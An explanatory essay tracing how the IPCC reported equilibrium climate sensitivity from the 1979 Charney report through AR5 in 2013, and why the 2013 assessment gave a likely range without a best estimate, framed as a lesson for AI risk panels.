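# Why the IPCC withheld a best estimate of climate sensitivity, and what AI risk panels can learn from it

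## Climate sensitivity and how the IPCC reported it up to 2007

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms when atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published an early calculation of it in 1896. Climate scientists use it to compare models and to summarize in one number how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has reported it in every major assessment since 1990, usually as a range with a central value. In 2013 the IPCC published only the range, because its sources of evidence pointed to different central values. In 2021 it gave a central value again, 3°C. The international panels that now assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments face a similar choice about what to publish,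 with far greater disagreement among their experts.

Climate scientists use two measures of climate sensitivity. The IPCC (2007) defined equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) as the change in global mean surface air temperature once the climate has reached a new equilibrium with doubled carbon dioxide. Doubling would raise the concentration from roughly 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation to about 550 ppm. Reaching the new equilibrium takes many centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly. Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment of doubling in a standard model experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, compounded, and so doubles in 70 years.

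In any model, TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat in year 70, which holds down the surface temperature. Across the complex models that the IPCC (2007) assessed for its fourth report, ECS averaged 3.26°C and TCR 1.76°C. Because of the ocean's delaying effect, models with quite different ECS can agree closely about the next few decades. ECS matters more for where the temperature eventually settles if governments hold carbon dioxide at a chosen level. ECS is a global average and gives no information about regional warming or abrupt change. The IPCC still used it, partly because many features of a model's climate scale with the global mean temperature, and partly because scientists measure that temperature fairly well.

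### Forcing, feedback and the long upper tail

Carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation travelling from the Earth's surface to space. When its concentration rises, the Earth for a time loses less energy than it receives from the Sun. Climate scientists use the term radiative forcing for such a change in the energy balance caused by an outside factor, and measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2007 lists other sources of forcing besides greenhouse gases: aerosols (fine airborne particles, most of which cool the planet), solar radiation and changes to the land surface.

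The surface warms in response, and a warmer surface sheds more energy. The feedback parameter is the extra energy that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming, in W/m² per °C. Warming stops when the extra loss has grown as large as the forcing, so that

ECS = forcing from doubled carbon dioxide ÷ size of the feedback parameter.

In 2021 the IPCC's central values were 3.93 W/m² for the forcing and 1.16 W/m² per °C for the feedback parameter, which give a sensitivity of about 3.4°C (3.93 ÷ 1.16). A smaller feedback parameter gives a higher sensitivity. Many papers write the parameter as a negative number because it stands for a loss of energy, but only its size enters the formula.

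In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated the feedback parameter in steps, taking the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide as about 4 W/m². Without feedbacks, a planet radiating as a simple black body would shed about 4 W/m² more for each degree of warming, so doubled carbon dioxide would warm it by 1°C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, which halves the parameter to about 2 and doubles the warming to 2°C. Warming also melts snow and ice, exposing darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. This lowers the parameter by perhaps another 0.3, to 1.7, and raises the warming to about 2.4°C.

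The effect of clouds is much harder to estimate. Low clouds mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, while high thin clouds mostly warm it by trapping heat. Charney and colleagues calculated that 1% more cloud at every level would cut the sunlight absorbed by 0.9 W/m² and the heat lost to space by 0.5 W/m². The net cooling of 0.4 W/m² would offset a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. But they had no good way to tell whether cloud cover would grow or shrink, or at what height. *Equilibrium and Transient Climate Sensitivity*, part of the IPCC's fourth report of 2007, still identified clouds as the main reason models differed, with low clouds contributing most.

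ECS depends on one divided by the feedback parameter, so equal steps in the parameter produce very unequal steps in warming, a difficulty that recurs throughout the history of ECS estimates. Here is the warming for a forcing of 3.93 W/m², with the parameter changing by 0.4 at each step.

| Feedback parameter (W/m² per °C) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|
| 1.96 | 2.0 |
| 1.56 | 2.5 |
| 1.16 | 3.4 |
| 0.76 | 5.2 |
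| 0.36 | 10.9 |

An even spread of uncertainty around a feedback parameter of 1.16 therefore becomes an uneven spread in ECS, which extends further above the central value than below it. The 1979 estimate was already uneven in this way. Charney and colleagues put the feedback parameter at 1.7, plus or minus 0.8, and obtained an ECS range of 1.6 to 4.5°C around a likely value of 2.4°C. The upper end is 2.1°C above that value and the lower end only 0.8°C below it.

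As a rule of thumb, a small error in the feedback parameter shifts ECS by roughly that error times the square of ECS, divided by the forcing. If the parameter is wrong by 0.1, an ECS of 2°C moves by about 0.1°C, and an ECS of 5°C moves by more than 0.6°C. Better measurements of the feedbacks therefore help least at high values of ECS, where the stakes are highest. Knutti and Hegerl concluded in a 2008 review that the physics of the response and uncertainty about the forcing make high values fundamentally difficult to rule out. Wagner and Zeckhauser pointed out in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* (2018) that adding carbon dioxide will not cool the planet, so scientists can cut off the lower tail of the distribution, but nothing comparable cuts off the upper one.

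A lopsided distribution also has no single obvious centre. Suppose the feedback parameter follows a bell curve centred on 1.16 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The median ECS is then 3.4°C, but the most probable value is about 2.8°C. Anyone giving one central figure for ECS has to choose between them, even if everyone agrees on the evidence.

### Where the estimates come from

Scientists estimate ECS in four main ways, which they call lines of evidence. Modellers double the carbon dioxide in a simulated atmosphere and ocean and measure the resulting warming. Other researchers use observations, theory and detailed simulations to study the physics of each feedback separately, then add up the contributions of water vapour, clouds, snow and ice. A third group compares the warming recorded since the 1800s with the forcing and the ocean's heat uptake over the same period. Specialists in past climates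 reconstruct how much colder or warmer the Earth was at some earlier time, such as the last ice age, and the forcing associated with that difference.

Each approach has a weakness. Estimating sensitivity from the temperature record, for example, requires knowing how much aerosols have masked the effect of greenhouse gases, and estimates of that masking vary widely. The IPCC (2007) judged that simulations of the coldest part of the last ice age broadly supported the range from the temperature record but did not constrain it tightly, because of uncertainty about tropical temperatures, the forcing and the models themselves. Most individual studies could not exclude values outside 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC argued that all the evidence together constrains sensitivity more strongly than any single part of it, an argument that assumes the lines of evidence agree reasonably well.

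### How the IPCC writes a report and rates its findings

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Scientific conferences in the mid-1980s had issued strong statements about climate change, but Pearce and Mahony (2023) recount that many people thought such a politically complex issue needed more than conference statements. An existing advisory group was small, short of money and arguably too distant from policymaking to be effective. After negotiations between the United States government and the WMO's Executive Council, governments became the owners of the new body. The IPCC assesses published research and conducts none itself. It has three working groups, and Working Group I covers the physical science, including climate sensitivity.

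Scientists write the reports. Each chapter has coordinating lead authors and lead authors, who are responsible for the text, and contributing authors, who supply particular pieces. Outside experts review the drafts, governments comment on the later ones, and the chapter's review editors check that the team has dealt properly with the comments. The fairly short introductory chapter of the 2013 report had two coordinating lead authors, five lead authors, sixteen contributing authors and three review editors.

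Scientists draft the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Delegates from the member governments then go through it line by line in a plenary session, with authors in the room to check that each change of wording still fits the underlying chapters. Governments accept the long report as a whole rather than line by line.

The IPCC's procedure for the summary took time to settle. For the first report, the IPCC (1990) presented a first draft of the summary to a meeting of lead authors in Edinburgh in February 1990, then sent a second draft out for the same wide peer review as the main report. A plenary at Windsor completed the report that May. At the Madrid plenary of November 1995, the draft summary was too long for governments to approve easily, and according to the IPCC (2007) it shrank to a short document with no figures and few numbers. Delegations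 from 99 countries took part when Working Group I met in Shanghai in January 2001, according to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001).

*Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC's working methods, describes consensus as central to the IPCC's mission since its first report. It traces this aim to the belief that effective climate policy needs shared knowledge that governments own jointly. When the aim is a text everyone can agree on, a number that people already accept has an advantage over one that would need defending.

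IPCC authors use two scales to describe how sure they are, which Cubasch, Wuebbles and colleagues (2013) explained for the fifth report in *Introduction*. Confidence is a verbal rating of how well founded a finding is, in five grades from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, used when authors can quantify it. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "extremely unlikely" at most 5%.

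The likelihood and confidence scales measure different things. In the IPCC's 2007 example, one can have high confidence that two throws of a die are extremely unlikely to give two sixes, and equally high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to land heads. The IPCC first drew this distinction carefully in 2007, when it still expressed confidence in numbers, with "high confidence" meaning about 8 chances in 10 of being correct. By 2013 it had dropped those numbers. It also changed the definition of "likely", which meant a chance of 66 to 90% in 2001 and 66% or more in later reports. These changes matter when comparing statements across reports.

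For a quantity such as ECS, the IPCC can publish a best estimate, a likely range or both. The best estimate is a single central value. The likely range is an interval with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, so the chance that the true value lies outside it can be as high as one in three. Neither can replace the other. A likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C is compatible with a best estimate of 2.5°C or 3.5°C, so a reader who sees only the range cannot tell whether the probability is concentrated near the bottom, middle or top.

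### The Charney report

The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C is older than the IPCC. In 1979 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent view of the carbon dioxide problem. The Academy convened nine scientists under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. One of them, Bert Bolin of the University of Stockholm, later became the IPCC's first chair. The group concluded that the most probable warming for doubled carbon dioxide was near 3°C, "with a probable error of ±1.5°C".

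The panel based its estimate mainly on five predictions from three-dimensional models of the atmosphere. Three came from Syukuro Manabe's group at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton and two from James Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. Only one of the five had been published. Another came from a manuscript awaiting publication, another from a research proposal, and two from personal communication. Manabe's runs gave about 3°C, 3°C and 2°C. Only the 2°C result came from a run with realistic geography and seasons, and the panel calculated it by halving the warming from quadrupled carbon dioxide. Hansen's runs gave 3.5°C and 3.9°C.

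Instead of averaging these results, Charney and colleagues asked in which direction each group's model was likely to be wrong. In Hansen's model, rising tropical air went too high and carried too much water vapour and cloud with it, while in Manabe's it did not rise far enough. The edge of the snow and ice also lay too close to the equator in one of Hansen's runs and too close to the pole in two of Manabe's. Both faults suggested that Hansen's group had overestimated the feedbacks and Manabe's had underestimated them. So the panel took 2°C, from Manabe's runs, as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs, as an upper bound.

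They then widened the interval by judgement to 1.5 to 4.5°C. They added a margin of 0.5°C at the low end, because they had found no evidence of a strong cooling feedback, and 1°C at the high end, because high clouds were so uncertain. The panel described its bounds as "at best informed guesses" and attached no probability to the range.

Gavin Schmidt's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), a post on the scientists' blog RealClimate, gives a simplified account in which Charney averaged a 2°C model and a 4°C model and added half a degree on either side. This produces the same range but leaves out the panel's reasons for using unequal margins. In 1979 the panel also checked its result against the simpler feedback calculation described above, which gave nearly the same range, 1.6 to 4.5°C. The central value from that calculation was 2.4°C, about 0.6°C below the panel's.

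### Four IPCC reports, 1990 to 2007

The range survived into the IPCC's reports and the central value did not.

| Assessment | Range for ECS | Central value | Probability assigned to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | near 3°C | none defined |
| IPCC, first report, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C | none defined |
| IPCC, second report, 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C | none defined |
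| IPCC, third report, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | none | none assigned |
| IPCC, fourth report (AR4), 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | about 3°C | likely (at least 66%) |

In 1990 the model results the IPCC considered ran from 1.9 to 5.2°C, and most were close to 4°C. Newer results were lower, so the IPCC chose a best estimate of 2.5°C. This was openly a judgement, since the best estimate was well below most model results and the top of the IPCC's range was below the highest one. The second report left the range and best estimate unchanged. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, notes that it kept the "best estimate" of 2.5°C for doubled carbon dioxide.

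In 2001 the IPCC no longer gave a central value. The Summary for Policymakers mentioned the sensitivity in a footnote about how the IPCC had calculated its projections. The IPCC had used a simple climate model to stand in for seven complex ones, with sensitivities from 1.7 to 4.2°C, and the footnote, which GreenFacts reproduces, compares this with "the commonly accepted range of 1.5 to 4.5°C". In 2007 the IPCC wrote that the third report had repeated the old range "with no confidence assigned", and elsewhere in the same volume that it had not indicated how probability was distributed inside the range.

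When the IPCC gave a range for climate sensitivity without a best estimate in 2013, commentators often thought it was doing so for the first time. Pearce (2013), writing on a University of Nottingham blog, treated the missing best estimate as a break with the previous approach. It was a break with the 2007 report, but the IPCC had also given no best estimate in 2001. The 2013 report was the first to state a reason for the omission in its summary.

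The Technical Summary of the 2007 report contributed to the confusion by stating that it had not previously been possible to provide a best estimate (IPCC, 2007). Taken literally, that is wrong, because the 1990 report gave one, and the opening chapter of the same 2007 volume recounts how it was chosen. The statement may have meant that no earlier central value had rested on a statistical analysis of observations, which would be fair.

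The 2001 report also left out probabilities for other numbers. Its most quoted finding was that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C over the twenty-first century. This range combined six scenarios of future emissions with the differences among climate models, and the IPCC did not indicate which parts of it were more probable. In 2007 the IPCC called this a failure in dealing with uncertainty and acknowledged that it made the result difficult to interpret and use.

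### Why the range did not move

By the late 1990s the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, had lasted almost twenty years, through large changes in models, data and methods. In a 1998 study, *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that assessors had kept the numbers, but that what the range represented and the reasons for believing it had changed from one assessment to the next. They called the range an anchor because it held together groups of people who understood it differently.

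In *Boundary Objects*, Lahn summarises the history of climate sensitivity given by van der Sluijs and colleagues. Modellers first used the concept as a convenient test for comparing one model with another. When they had to explain their results to policymakers, the same number became a shorthand for how much warming to expect. Bolin presented the range as one of his key messages to the first conference of the parties to the United Nations climate convention, in Berlin in 1995. By then diplomats treated climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the planet, which created a demand for research to determine its value. Lahn follows van der Sluijs and colleagues in classing it as a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something that different communities can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means.

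The record supports much of this. The justification for the range did change. In 1979 the range came from two model groups, with margins added by judgement. In 1990 it came from a larger set of models whose results did not all fit inside it. In 2001 the summary's only justification was that the range was commonly accepted. The 1990 range is the strongest evidence, since a panel starting afresh from results between 1.9 and 5.2°C would be very unlikely to arrive at 1.5 to 4.5°C. However, newer results gave the panel a scientific reason to favour lower values, so the match with the old range may partly reflect those results as well as habit.

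Scientists have objected when people sometimes conclude from the unchanged range that nothing was learned. In Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler disputes that the uncertainty has stayed the same since 1979. The IPCC said in 2007 that understanding had clearly grown between Charney and its own third report, even though the range had not changed. A range can also stay the same because it was about right to begin with, and the agreement between two methods in 1979 is some evidence that this one was.

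These replies and the anchoring thesis are compatible, and they were so hard to tell apart because the IPCC gave no probabilities for its range until 2007. If more evidence supports the same interval, that interval should become more likely to contain the true value. But without a stated probability, a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C looks the same whether it has a 60% or a 90% chance of being right, so readers could not tell whether there had been any progress.

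### The fourth report

In July 2004 the IPCC held a workshop on climate sensitivity in Paris to prepare for its next assessment. In the workshop report, the IPCC (2004) noted that the estimate had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C, an uncertainty of a factor of three, through three assessments, and called it central to discussion of the subject.

AR4, published in 2007, changed the format of the estimate and, for the first time, the numbers. The IPCC judged that ECS was likely to be between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C, and very unlikely (less than a 10% chance) to be below the old lower bound of 1.5°C. It drew on complex models, the evolution of temperature over the past 150 years, the rapid cooling after volcanic eruptions, reconstructions of the past thousand years, and the last ice age. Understanding of water vapour had also improved. The IPCC estimated that water vapour feedback,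 combined with the related change in how temperature falls with height, was about 1 W/m² per °C, which amplifies global warming by about half.

The IPCC wrote that it could not exclude values substantially above 4.5°C, although they agreed less well with observations, and that some studies did not rule out 6°C or more. One reason was that aerosol cooling might have cancelled most of the greenhouse forcing over the twentieth century. The observed warming would then have come from a very small net forcing, which would imply high sensitivity. The other reason was that studies produced different probability distributions from different starting assumptions, and the IPCC knew of no well-established way to combine them. It therefore declined to give a "very likely" range or an upper limit at the 95% level.

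AR4 gave a central value for ECS but explicitly made no claims about the upper end beyond what the evidence supported. The central value let officials translate a concentration target into a single figure for eventual warming. Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes the same warming, so ECS can be scaled to any stable concentration. A level of 450 ppm is roughly 0.7 of a doubling above the pre-industrial level, and 0.7 times 3°C gives the IPCC's best estimate of 2.1°C of eventual warming, with a likely range of 1.4 to 3.1°C. The best estimate was 2.9°C for 550 ppm, with a likely range of 1.9 to 4.4°C, and 5.5°C for 1,000 ppm, with a likely range of 3.7 to 8.3°C.

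In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, which then become anchored "in the minds of policy-makers" through numerical estimates. They were concerned with what officials stop looking at once they have a central figure, whereas van der Sluijs and colleagues had been concerned with a range that stayed the same among scientists and assessors. They thought that governments had by then accepted the basic science, and that it had become equally important for them to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus may leave out or play down. AR4 mentioned the possibility of 6°C but gave no probability for it, while its 3°C figure came with a table of consequences.

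## Why the 2013 report gave no best estimate

The second-order draft of the IPCC's fifth report (AR5), which outside experts and governments reviewed together, kept the 2007 report's likely ECS range of 2 to 4.5°C and most likely value near 3°C. The final draft, which went to governments on 7 June 2013, lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and gave no central value. That September the IPCC approved a Summary for Policymakers with a footnote explaining that it could give no best estimate. The IPCC has since published the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, which reveal a good deal about the reasons for the change but very little about who decided it.

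### Two versions of Box 12.2

The IPCC's overall judgement on climate sensitivity appeared in Box 12.2, a short text in the chapter on long-term climate change. The box had to combine results from separate teams into one statement. It drew on several other chapters, including one on past climates, one on how well models reproduce the present climate and one on the causes of observed warming. In the IPCC's *Expert and Government Review Comments*, a table of remarks on the draft chapter with the authors' replies, the American reviewer Chris Forest complained that the box nearly repeated parts of the chapter on observed warming. The authors replied that they had repeated some sentences deliberately, so that readers could trace the judgement from each chapter to the box.

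The table compares the box in the second-order draft of the IPCC's *WGI Fifth Assessment Report* with the box in the published chapter, *Long-term Climate Change*. It includes the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted.

| Quantity | Second-order draft | Published chapter |
|---|---|---|
| ECS, likely range | 2 to 4.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
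| ECS, most likely value | near 3°C | none |
| ECS, low values | very likely above 1.5°C | extremely unlikely below 1°C |
| ECS, high values | very unlikely above about 6 to 7°C | very unlikely above 6°C |
| TCR, likely range | 1.2 to 2.6°C | 1 to 2.5°C |
| TCR, most likely value | near 1.8°C | none |
| TCRE, range | 0.8 to 3°C (very likely) | 0.8 to 2.5°C (likely) |
| TCRE, best estimate | 1.5 to 2.0°C | none |

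The published box omitted all three of the draft's central values. The draft put the chance of an ECS below 1.5°C at less than 10%, but the published box made 1.5°C the bottom of the likely range. If the probability outside that range were split evenly between the two sides, the chance of a value below 1.5°C could be as high as 17%. The published box was slightly firmer about high values. It called an ECS above 6°C very unlikely, where the draft had given the threshold as 6 to 7°C.

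They also changed their description of the evidence. In the draft, they wrote that newer studies of twentieth-century warming largely confirmed the 2 to 4.5°C range, and that almost all of the few studies arguing for low values had drawn criticism. In the published box, they wrote that a few studies argued for "very low" values and that many of these had drawn criticism. They now had medium confidence in a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, based on the newer studies of warming and evidence from past climates and feedbacks, and high confidence when they included the climate models.

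The IPCC stressed that its confidence was much higher than when earlier assessments had given the same range. It credited longer and better observations, a clearer human influence on the record, more evidence from past climates and more realistic models. Those are good reasons, but part of the gain in confidence since 2007 came from extending the range downward by half a degree. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, even without new evidence.

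### Observed warming against climate models

The IPCC attributed the lower limit to new studies of observed temperature change, which used longer records from the atmosphere and ocean. Such studies start from the planet's energy balance. Since the 1800s, outside factors have added a certain forcing. The ocean has absorbed part of the extra energy, and the warmer surface has shed the rest to space. Dividing that remainder by the warming gives the feedback parameter, so

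ECS = forcing from doubled carbon dioxide × observed warming ÷ (total forcing − heat uptake).

*Energy Budget Constraints on Climate Response* (Otto et al., 2013) applied this method to the decade 2000 to 2009, compared with 1860 to 1879. It used 0.75°C of warming, 1.95 W/m² of total forcing, 0.65 W/m² of heat uptake and 3.44 W/m² of forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Subtracting the heat uptake from the total forcing leaves 1.30 W/m² of extra heat loss for 0.75°C of warming, or about 1.73 W/m² per °C. Dividing 3.44 by 1.73 gives an ECS of 2.0°C. Using the IPCC's figure of 3.7 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide, from Box 12.2, would raise the estimate only to 2.1°C.

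The total forcing has a much larger effect, and it is uncertain because of the masking by aerosols. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of total forcing, with the other inputs unchanged. It also gives the matching estimate of TCR, which researchers calculate from the same data by leaving out the heat uptake (3.44 × 0.75 ÷ total forcing).

| Assumed total forcing (W/m²) | ECS (°C) | TCR (°C) |
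|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.95 (Otto and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.70 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.45 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.20 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

Lowering the forcing by 0.5 W/m², about a quarter, raises ECS from 2.0 to 3.2°C, because a smaller forcing then produces the same warming. ECS rises faster than TCR because its calculation divides by the forcing minus heat uptake, so the same cut removes a larger share of the divisor. The other inputs matter less. Raising heat uptake from 0.65 to 0.85 W/m² would give an ECS of 2.3°C. If natural variability had temporarily hidden 0.1°C of warming, the corrected ECS would be 2.2°C.

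Climate models gave higher values. The IPCC relied mainly on the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The ECS of these models ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C and averaged 3.2°C, so even the lowest value was slightly above the central estimate of Otto and colleagues. Researchers had also varied the uncertain settings of individual models to create many versions of each, and compared the results with features of the observed climate, such as average temperatures and rainfall. Versions with an ECS of 3 to 4°C had the smallest errors for many of these features. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* concluded that a model with an ECS below 2°C could hardly reproduce the present climate credibly.

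The IPCC saw weaknesses in both the studies of observed warming and the climate models. The studies needed models to estimate how the climate responds to forcing, so they were not purely observational. Ocean heat uptake remained substantially uncertain, and unusual natural variability over a short period could distort the results. The climate models still had difficulty simulating clouds. The IPCC also noted that warming to date reflects the feedbacks operating now, and that in some models sensitivity increases as the climate continues to warm.

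Both methods had faults, so the IPCC had no obvious reason to prefer either central value. The published box describes the estimates from observed warming, past climates and models as consistent within their uncertainties. This is compatible with withholding a best estimate, because two ranges can overlap over most of their length while their most probable values are more than a degree apart.

### Aerosols and a circular estimate

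Reviewers of the second-order draft had noticed the tension. The draft gave a sensitivity range of 2 to 4.5°C, but it also reduced the IPCC's estimate of how much aerosols cool the planet through their effect on clouds, which raised the total forcing since industrialisation. The Swedish reviewer Henning Rodhe found such high sensitivities very difficult to reconcile with the new forcing. He also doubted that the CMIP5 models would have matched the observed warming so well if modellers had run them with so little aerosol cooling. The American reviewer Haroon Kheshgi asked the IPCC to discuss what the weaker aerosol cooling implied for climate sensitivity, and it added a short discussion.

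Another reviewer, the American scientist Stephen Schwartz, quantified the problem in a comment on a nearby passage. Long-lived greenhouse gases exerted a forcing of 2.6 W/m² in 2010. With an ECS of 3°C and a forcing of 3.7 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide, the planet should eventually warm by 2.1°C. Subtracting the 0.4 W/m² still going into the ocean lowers the expected warming to date to 1.8°C, but the observed warming was 0.8°C. Schwartz argued that lower sensitivity, a strong offset from aerosols, or both could explain the gap.

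The ECS that fits the observed warming of 0.8°C depends on how much of the greenhouse forcing was cancelled by aerosols and other factors. On Schwartz's figures, an ECS of 3°C fits if they cancelled about 1.2 W/m², and an ECS of 2°C fits if they cancelled about 0.7 W/m². A difference of 0.5 W/m² in this poorly known offset therefore separates the central value of 2007 from the value Otto and colleagues found. The chapter's authors told Schwartz that they disagreed with the argument, and cut their discussion of it to a neutral sentence on the studies' different positions.

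Their reply to Rodhe revealed a flaw in the draft. Its forcing estimate relied partly on inverse studies, which infer the aerosol effect by calculating how much cooling would make the forcing agree with the observed warming. That calculation requires an assumption about climate sensitivity. In Schwartz's example, someone who assumes an ECS of 3°C concludes that aerosols offset 1.2 W/m², leaving a total forcing of 1.4 W/m². Putting that forcing into the energy-budget formula gives an ECS of 3°C again, and starting with 2°C gives 2°C. Either way, the calculation returns the assumed value without testing it against the observations.

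The IPCC authors acknowledged this problem. They wrote that the final draft would estimate aerosol forcing without the indirect studies, which would produce a larger range, and would check separately whether forcing, sensitivity and observed warming agreed. The correction removed an unjustified constraint on the forcing, which allowed a wider range of ECS without directly favouring either side. The table of energy-budget results above shows how much the ECS estimate varies when the forcing changes by a few tenths of a watt.

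Reviewers also asked how to treat recent studies. Stephen Gaalema, from the United States, thought giving them more weight would lower the top of the likely range for TCR from 2.6 to 2.4°C. The authors answered that they already gave recent studies more weight and that Gaalema had supplied no specific evidence. The published figure was 2.5°C. The authors declined to consider a new analysis by Skeie and colleagues because a journal had not accepted it in time.

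None of the reviewers who commented on the box asked the authors to drop the central value of 3°C. They asked whether it still fitted the forcing and how the authors had treated particular papers. The authors' replies describe plans for the final draft in some detail but do not mention dropping the value.

### Why the authors did not calculate a combined value

Several research groups had tried to resolve the disagreement with Bayesian methods. In these methods, researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe before seeing the data, and then update it with the data. They can use the result from one line of evidence as the prior for the next. Some groups, for example, started with the range of ECS implied by the last ice age and updated it with data on twentieth-century warming. This gave a narrower range than either source alone.

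The IPCC found no consensus in the published literature on a formal method for combining lines of evidence. It objected that such methods assume the lines are independent, when they might share errors, for instance because researchers use the same models to interpret them. It also objected that the methods assume each line is unbiased and its stated uncertainty is complete.

An invented example shows why these assumptions matter more when the lines of evidence disagree. Suppose the observed warming gives 2.0°C and the models give 3.2°C, each with a standard error of 1°C. If the errors are independent, the standard formula gives a combined value of 2.6°C with a standard error of 0.7°C. The standard error would be the same if both sources had given 2.6°C, because the formula for it doesn't depend on the distance between the two estimates. If the two sources share half of their error variance,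 the standard error is about 0.9°C. And if one of them is biased, which the gap might suggest, the combined value averages a good estimate with a bad one.

The choice of prior was another difficulty. Many researchers had used a uniform prior, which treats every value of ECS in some interval as equally probable before anyone looks at the data. A uniform prior is less neutral than it seems, since one from 0 to 10°C assigns a 55% probability to values above 4.5°C. The warming record constrains high values only weakly, so much of that probability can remain after the analysis. Annan and Hargreaves criticised uniform priors in a 2011 paper and argued that ECS had a less than 5% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The IPCC noted that all the methods were sensitive to the assumed prior.

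These objections explain why AR5 has no calculated central value, but not why the authors withdrew the 3°C given as most likely in the second-order draft. That draft already contained the same objections in similar words. Its most likely value was a judgement made without formally combining the evidence, and the authors could have made another in the published chapter. Between the two versions, they had changed their view of the evidence from observed warming.

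### The experts' probabilities

The second-order draft also reported an expert elicitation by Zickfeld and colleagues (2010), who used a structured procedure to collect probability judgements from fourteen climate experts. On average, the experts put a 22% chance on an ECS above 4.5°C. The IPCC compared this with the figure of under 5% from Annan and Hargreaves, which several other studies supported, and concluded that there was still little consensus on the probability of high sensitivity.

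The disagreement affected the likely range as well as the tail. A likely range can leave out at most about a third of the probability, so if 22% lay above 4.5°C, no more than about 11% could lie below 2°C. If less than 5% lay above 4.5°C, nearly 30% could lie below 2°C.

The published box includes neither the 22% nor the figure of under 5%. The IPCC cited the elicitation by Zickfeld and colleagues and an older one from 1995, and noted that elicitations had received some criticism. It did not use them formally, "because the experts base their opinion on the same studies as we assess". Treating the elicitation as further evidence would have counted those studies twice.

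That argument does not rule out elicitation as a way of combining evidence. The IPCC team also weighed the same studies and arrived at probabilities, and the Technical Summary says it combined the estimates by expert judgement. But an elicitation records each expert's answer separately, so readers can see how far the experts disagree. The IPCC's procedure left only the wording the team had agreed on. Eliciting estimates from the AR5 team would have shown how many members still favoured 3°C, and whether the rest preferred a lower value or none. Caution about the 2010 elicitation was still reasonable, because it had only fourteen participants and their answers predated much of the new evidence.

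The criticism that the IPCC cited went further. David Stainforth, a British reviewer, pointed the report's authors to a paper he had written with Millner and two other colleagues, which appeared online in 2012 and which the IPCC cited as Millner and colleagues (2013). According to his summary, probabilities cannot represent what scientists know about quantities such as climate sensitivity, because their understanding is partly ambiguous. For example, an expert may be unable to decide whether the chance of exceeding 4.5°C is closer to 10% or to 30%, and asking for a single figure hides this. The report's authors accepted the comment and added the reference.

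If Millner and colleagues are right, their objection applies to the IPCC's own likely range as much as to the elicitation, since a likely range is also a statement of probability. The objection would then justify less precise statements throughout, but the IPCC used it only to explain its treatment of elicitations.

### From the June draft to Stockholm

The final draft of the long report, the IPCC's *Climate Change 2013* (2013), was dated 7 June. Its Technical Summary, which connects the chapters to the much shorter Summary for Policymakers, already gave the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C with no central value. It also described the conflict in full, with observed warming fitting best in the lower part of the range and models in the upper part. But it did not mention that a best estimate was missing, or give a reason. Readers would have had to compare it with the 2007 report to notice the omission.

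Governments met the authors in Stockholm from 23 to 26 September 2013 to approve the Summary for Policymakers. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers United Nations environmental meetings, briefly describes the discussion of climate sensitivity in its *Summary report, 23–26 September 2013* (2013). Several delegations, including Australia and the Netherlands, thought that the fall in the lower limit from 2°C could confuse policymakers and suggested adding that the new limit was the same as in earlier assessments. The lead authors replied that comparing the result with each previous report would be difficult. The meeting settled on a sentence noting that the upper limit was the same as in 2007.

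The Bulletin does not mention any discussion of the missing best estimate. But the approved summary had a footnote attributing the omission to "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies", which Pearce quoted on the day the summary came out. The Bulletin does not record whether delegates asked for the footnote or the authors supplied it, or whether anyone objected.

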